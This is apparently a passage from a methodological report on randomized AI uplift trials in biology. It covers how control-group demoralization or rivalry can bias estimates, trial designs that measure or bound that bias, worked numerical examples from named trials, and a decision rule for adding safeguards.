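A model with small marginal uplift over its predecessor may still be dangerous, because the predecessor may already be dangerous. Repeated marginal comparisons can also hide a large change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared to boiling a frog slowly. Suppose a developer's threshold for concern is 5 points over the previous model, and each of five successive models adds 4. No model crosses the threshold, but together they raise performance by 20 points. The developer could prevent this by comparing every later model with the same old one. It would still need to estimate what that old model adds over no AI, and participants in the control group would know they had no AI.

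## Measuring the reaction and bounding the bias

Researchers who can't stop participants from reacting to their assignment can look for signs of a reaction, or vary what participants know and check whether their scores change. If a trial is too small for either, they can calculate how large a reaction would have to be to overturn its result.

### What researchers can record

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers ask participants about their motivation, confidence and attitudes to AI, and set them a practice task, before they learn which group they are in. Suppose a biologist says she expects to score 50 without AI, then lowers her estimate to 40 when she learns she is in the control group. The drop suggests that her assignment discouraged her. If researchers had asked only after she knew her group, they couldn't have distinguished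 her from someone who had expected 40 all along.

| What researchers record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, before and after assignment | How far assignment changed expectations | Whether the change affected the work |
| Motivation and preferred group, before assignment | Who is likely to be disappointed | Whether disappointed people give up or try harder |
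| Hours worked and breaks | Whether one group put in more time | Whether the tool or the assignment caused the difference |
| Searches, prompts and revisions | Persistence, and some forbidden AI use | Thinking away from the screen, and AI use on other devices |
| Unfinished sections and withdrawals | Who stopped early | Whether they lost heart or got stuck |

Expectations are easy to record but are weak evidence of bias, because in the experiments with sham AI they often rose while performance hardly changed. Asking about expectations can also introduce bias, since a participant who has to predict her score with and without AI learns that the trial compares the two.

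Repeated measurements during the task are hard to interpret. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang, participants recorded their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals. People with LLMs were more confident at every point, and their answers improved over time on most of the task sets, while the control group's barely changed. This lack of improvement could mean that the control group had given up, or that it was trying hard at questions beyond its reach. The control group did not seem more dispirited than the LLM group. An automated analysis of the written responses found signs of frustration more often among people with LLMs, by 38.6 percentage points.

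*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than test whether uplift occurred, partly because nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from them. Description would help with reactions to assignment, since an interview can reveal that someone stopped out of annoyance. But it wouldn't show how much the annoyance lowered their score, and developers do sometimes set numerical thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2025.

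### Why adjusting for effort can add bias

The AI evaluation guidelines recommend reporting results with and without controls for time. This is reasonable as long as readers don't assume the adjusted figure is the more accurate one. Assignment affects how long people work, so if the two groups worked different hours, comparing only people who worked equally long can give a result further from the truth than the raw figure.

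Suppose an AI system lets weaker biologists finish sooner but doesn't improve anyone's score. Half the participants are strong and score 60, the other half are weak and score 40, and AI changes neither score. The strong participants take 8 hours in either group, while the weak ones take 8 hours with AI and 14 without.

| Who is compared | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
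| Only people who worked 8 hours | 50 | 60 | −10 |

In this example, the AI has no effect on scores, and comparing all participants correctly shows no effect. Among people who worked 8 hours, the AI appears to lower scores by 10 points, because all the control participants who finished that quickly were strong. A regression that adjusts for hours also gives −10. Nobody reacted to their assignment, so there was no bias to correct, and the adjustment introduced one.

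Researchers can safely adjust for how long people spent on a practice task before assignment, but it is better to report hours worked after assignment as a separate result. Here the AI did not change the average score of 50, but it cut the average working time from 11 hours to 8.

### Changing the reaction without hiding the tool

The simplest change is to promise the control group access to the AI afterwards, which the guidelines recommend on ethical grounds. Researchers could test whether the promise affects scores by making it to a random half of the control group at the start and to the other half at the end. But the promise may be hard to keep. A developer can't hand out a model that lacks safeguards, such as the one used in the Mythos Preview trial, and access to the ordinary version will matter little to participants if it is about to go on sale. Promising later access also doesn't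 reduce rivalry, because it doesn't change the motivation of a biologist who wants to prove that she can manage without AI.

In a crossover design, everyone works both with and without AI, so nobody misses out altogether. Comparing each person's two scores also makes the estimate more precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover with 20 people has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, compared with about 9 for two groups of ten. The design takes twice as much of each expert's time and requires a second task of equal difficulty.

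People also can't unlearn what the AI taught them. Suppose participants score 60 with AI, whichever task comes first, and 50 without it if they do the unaided task first. Those who start with AI pick up a method that raises their later unaided score to 54. The average without AI is then 52, and the estimated uplift is 8 points instead of 10. Comparing only the first tasks removes this error, but it discards half the data and leaves an ordinary open trial.

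Participants in a crossover trial can still be keener on one half of the work than the other. Zhang had ten participants alternate between tasks with and without LLMs in a fixed order, so they could tell which kind came next. Anyone who found unaided work tedious could save energy for the tasks with AI. Some of METR's developers did something similar when they left their unaided tasks unfinished.

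Performance pay gives the control group a reason to keep trying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones, so that participants are about as motivated as the people who pose the threat being studied. But if AI helps people score faster, equal pay per point gives AI users more for each hour of work. At $20 a point, an AI user who scores 6 points an hour earns $120, while a control participant who scores 5 earns $100. Ranking participants only within their own group, and paying the same bonuses in each group, would equalize the incentive.

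Bonuses cost money, and *STREAM* warns that they may tempt participants to break the rules. Zhang reports that most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay without performance incentives, and so had little reason to cheat, but they also had less reason to persevere. On supervised devices, forbidden AI use is easier to detect than half-hearted effort, so performance pay is probably the better choice. For work at home, hourly pay without bonuses may be better.

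### A control group that never hears about the AI

Researchers can measure the control group's reaction directly by adding a second control group that doesn't know anyone has AI. They recruit everybody for a study of how biologists write protocols, randomly assign them to three groups, and only then tell two of the groups about the AI. With the numbers from the earlier example of an enthusiastic AI group and a disappointed control group, the results would be:

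| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI group | 63 |
| Control participants who know about the AI group | 46 |
| Control participants who don't | 50 |

The control group's reaction is 46 − 50, or −4 points. Comparing the AI group with the uninformed group gives an uplift of 13 points. This comparison removes the control group's disappointment from the estimate but leaves in the 3 points from the AI group's enthusiasm.

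This is the best of these designs for detecting rivalry or demoralization, but also the most demanding. Recruiters can't advertise the AI to attract volunteers, an ethics board has to approve the omission, and participants may guess what was omitted once they are told not to use chatbots.

Detecting a 4-point reaction takes about 100 people in each group, as many as detecting a 4-point difference between two models. A developer that can't recruit that many at once could add a few uninformed participants to its trial of each new model and pool the results, as long as it keeps the task and instructions the same.

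### Varying the chance of getting the tool

In *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to measure how patients' beliefs about their treatment affect the results of drug trials. Researchers randomly give some patients a high chance of receiving the real drug and others a low chance, tell them their odds truthfully, and then assign drug or placebo at those odds without revealing which. Among patients on the same treatment, any systematic difference between those with high and low odds comes from what they believed. When Chassang and colleagues re-examined six trials of two antidepressants that had used different odds, belief seemed to increase the benefit of one of the drugs.

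The design carries over most easily to a comparison of two AI models whose identity researchers have hidden. Suppose half the participants hear that they have a 25% chance of getting the newer model and the other half a 75% chance. The middle two rows of the table are the results, and the outer rows extend them in a straight line:

| Stated chance of the new model | Old model | New model | Difference |
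|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (extrapolated) | 54 | 56 | 2 |
| 25% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| 75% | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 58 | 64 | 6 |

In an open trial, where people know which model they have, those with the old model would score 54 and those with the new one would score 64, an apparent difference of 10 points. The table divides those points as the equation from the Tanzanian seed trial does. The new model's direct effect is 2 points, another 4 come from optimism that would help with either model, and the last 4 come from optimism that helps only with the new one.

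Four cells require many participants. Because the stated odds have to be true, a trial with 80 participants would have only 10 in each of the two rarer cells. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 2-point gap between the differences of 3 and 5 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The straight line is also an assumption, since someone who is certain may behave quite differently from someone who is 75% sure.

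In a comparison of AI with no AI, participants learn which they have as soon as they start, so the odds of getting the AI can only affect how they feel about their assignment. Missing out after a 75% chance is probably more disappointing than missing out after a 25% chance. If control participants average 47 in the first case and 49 in the second, extrapolating in a straight line suggests that people with no chance of getting the AI would average 50. But those people may still want to beat the people who have it. The design can therefore measure the effect of disappointment, but not the effect of any rivalry that doesn't depend on the odds.

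### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran over eight weeks in 2025, used none of these designs, but its records allow a partial check for reactions.

Several of the trial's rules limited how much participants' reactions to their assignment could affect the results. People who refused random assignment couldn't enter, which kept the groups comparable but excluded anyone who would work only with AI. The four-hour course in using LLMs came before assignment and used general exercises, so it didn't give one group an advantage on the tasks. The groups then worked in separate rooms, where control participants couldn't watch the others' progress. Nobody could study for the tasks outside the sessions, so a determined control participant could concentrate harder but couldn't put in extra hours.

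Dropout was nearly equal, with 64 of 76 people in the control group and 64 of 77 in the AI group meeting the attendance rule. The main analysis included everyone and classed the other 25 as non-completers. Widespread resentment would probably have led more of the control group to leave, so the similar dropout rates are fair evidence against strong demoralization, though people in the two groups may have left for different reasons.

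In a secondary analysis of only the participants who met the attendance rule, AI's advantage in the cell culture task grew from 14 to 17 percentage points, and the p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025. Assignment can also affect attendance, so this comparison carries the same risk as adjusting for hours. The change looks harmless here. The analysis excluded 12 control participants, 10 of whom had failed the task, and 13 AI users, 11 of whom had failed, so the success rate rose in both groups. Hong and colleagues were still right to rely on the full sample.

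Average effort ratings were similar in the two groups: 5.7 in both in the first week, and 5.4 in the control group and 5.1 in the AI group in the last week, with standard deviations of about 2. This similarity is weaker evidence against a large reaction than it seems, because participants rated only the tasks they were working on, so anyone who abandoned a task stopped rating it.

The biggest gap in the records is at the start, because the surveys that Hong and colleagues call "baseline" took place in the fifth session, when participants had already known their group for days. These surveys can't show whether assignment changed anyone's attitude. But confidence and attitudes to LLMs were almost the same in both groups at that point, which suggests that the first few days hadn't made the groups very different.

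None of this makes up for the small numbers in the main comparison. Four people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). If two of those five finished only because they were unusually determined, the control rate without that effect would be 3.9%, lower than the AI group's.

### Wrong advice or a reaction

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, proposed that the models often gave wrong advice, an explanation that involves no reaction to assignment. They based this on AI users' conversations and on the notebooks, in which only 29 of 60 people had made workable choices at a planning step where LLMs should have been especially useful. The mid-2025 models were also much worse than 2026 models at handling the poorly written prompts one would expect from novices.

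Rivalry could have produced the same null result by improving the control group's performance. The forecasts for the trial make this less likely, since a control group motivated by rivalry should have beaten its forecast, but this one fell short by about 5 percentage points. The AI group fell short by about 22. The forecasters may have underestimated how hard the work was for everyone, but that wouldn't explain why the AI group missed its forecast by so much more. Mistakes by the models would explain the difference.

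Too much trust in the AI is harder to rule out, because wrong advice does harm only when people follow it. Some of that trust may have come from expectations participants brought with them, which is a reaction to assignment, and some from the models' fluent answers, which is part of the tool's effect. In Zhang's study, novices who deferred more to the models did better, presumably because the models' answers were usually better than their own. Deferring would hurt their performance at a step where the models were often wrong.

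Different data would separate the three explanations:

| Comparison | Wrong advice | Rivalry in the control group | Too much initial trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users' mistakes and the advice they received | Mistakes match the advice | No particular match | Mistakes match the advice, even where users had reason to doubt it |
| Control participants who never hear about the AI group | Same results as informed ones | Worse results than informed ones | Same results as informed ones |
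| AI users who hear beforehand that the model makes mistakes | Little change if they can't spot the mistakes | No change | Better results |
| A repeat with a more accurate model | AI group improves | Control group still does unusually well | AI group improves |

Researchers can make the first comparison with existing records. It would be worth applying the stricter coding to the control group's notebooks as well. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original coding, which Rodriguez and colleagues found too generous for the AI group. If control participants made as many mistakes when requesting materials, the models' errors would explain why AI failed to help but would not imply that it did harm. The other three comparisons need new trials.

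For now, wrong advice is the better-supported explanation, because the transcripts contain the errors. Nobody has comparable direct evidence of rivalry or excessive initial trust in this trial.

### How far a reaction could move the Mythos Preview result

The trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists is too small to estimate a reaction, but one can ask how much a reaction of a given size would matter. The reported mean scores are 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Holding the AI group's score fixed, suppose that knowing their assignment changed the control group's scores by a proportion r, which is negative for demoralization and positive for rivalry. Then:

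undisturbed control score = 0.37 ÷ (1 + r)

| Assumed reaction in the control group | Undisturbed control score | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoralization cut scores by 42% | 0.64 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Demoralization cut scores by 20% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Demoralization cut scores by 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No reaction | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Rivalry raised scores by 10% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
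| Rivalry raised scores by 16% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.0 |

Demoralization would have to cut the control group's scores by about 42% to explain the whole gap. If scores rise in proportion to hours worked, that is equivalent to every control participant leaving after a little more than 9 of the 16 hours. People usually earn more points in the early hours than in the late ones, so they would have had to leave even earlier. A reaction as large as the disputed one among Tanzanian farmers, whose harvests were 23% lower when they knew they had traditional seed, would still leave a gap of 0.16. Demoralization alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

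Rivalry can distort the ratio more easily than the gap. If it raised control scores by just over 16%, it could hide a ratio above 2, the signal Anthropic registered in an earlier round. A proud expert could plausibly put in that much extra effort.

The AI group may have reacted too. If enthusiasm raised its score by 10% and demoralization lowered the control group's by 10%, the gap without these reactions would be only 0.17. If the AI group instead made less effort and its score fell by 10%, while rivalry raised the control group's by 10%, the gap would be 0.37. These are the extreme combinations, and the published results don't show which is closer to the truth.

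Chance could matter as much as these reactions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between groups of 12 and 6 people would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, which is larger than the effect of a 10% reaction in the control group. The groups may also have worked in different rounds. An evaluator should add these uncertainties to the range for reactions, because the table doesn't show the whole range of possible results.

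### When missing real uplift is the costlier error

An evaluator who doesn't know whether control participants gave up or competed can reasonably assume that the two effects cancel out when making a best estimate. If a 10% loss and a 10% gain are equally likely, the average of the two corrected gaps is still about 0.27. But this assumption is a poor basis for deciding whether a model might be dangerous. That decision depends on how likely the uplift is to exceed a threshold, and when the best estimate is below the threshold, uncertainty makes exceeding it more likely.

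Suppose that missing a dangerous uplift would cost k times as much as adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile if the probability that the true uplift exceeds the threshold is greater than:

1 ÷ (1 + k)

If missing real uplift is as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the evaluator should add safeguards when the probability of real uplift is above 50%. If missing it is nine times as bad, she should add them when the probability is above 10%. If the measured ratio is 1.7, the threshold is 2, and there is a 15% chance that rivalry has hidden a true ratio above 2, safeguards would be justified in the second case but not in the first.

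The harm from a miss depends partly on whether the developer can correct it. In METR's account of lessons from the novice trial, one of the trial's organisers argues that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds more uplift. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This argument fails for a release that nobody can reverse, so the evaluator should give more weight to the possibility of rivalry in that case. The same account advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, which also reduces the harm from a false alarm.

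False alarms still do harm, since safeguards sometimes make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions. The organiser also says it isn't yet known whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. An evaluator who wants to be cautious should therefore publish the unadjusted uplift estimate with the range around it, and build the caution into the decision rule. Raising the estimate would mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose, such as a laboratory director deciding whether to buy the model.

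The range also needs an upper limit, because an evaluator who can assume any amount of rivalry can make every model look dangerous. Evaluators can set this limit using records from before participants were assigned to groups. For example, a practice task with the same time limit might show that control participants would ordinarily use 14 of their 16 hours. Working all 16 would give them about 14% more time, so if scores rise no faster than hours worked, the extra time can raise scores by at most about 14%. An evaluator who assumes a larger effect needs evidence that participants also got more done per hour.
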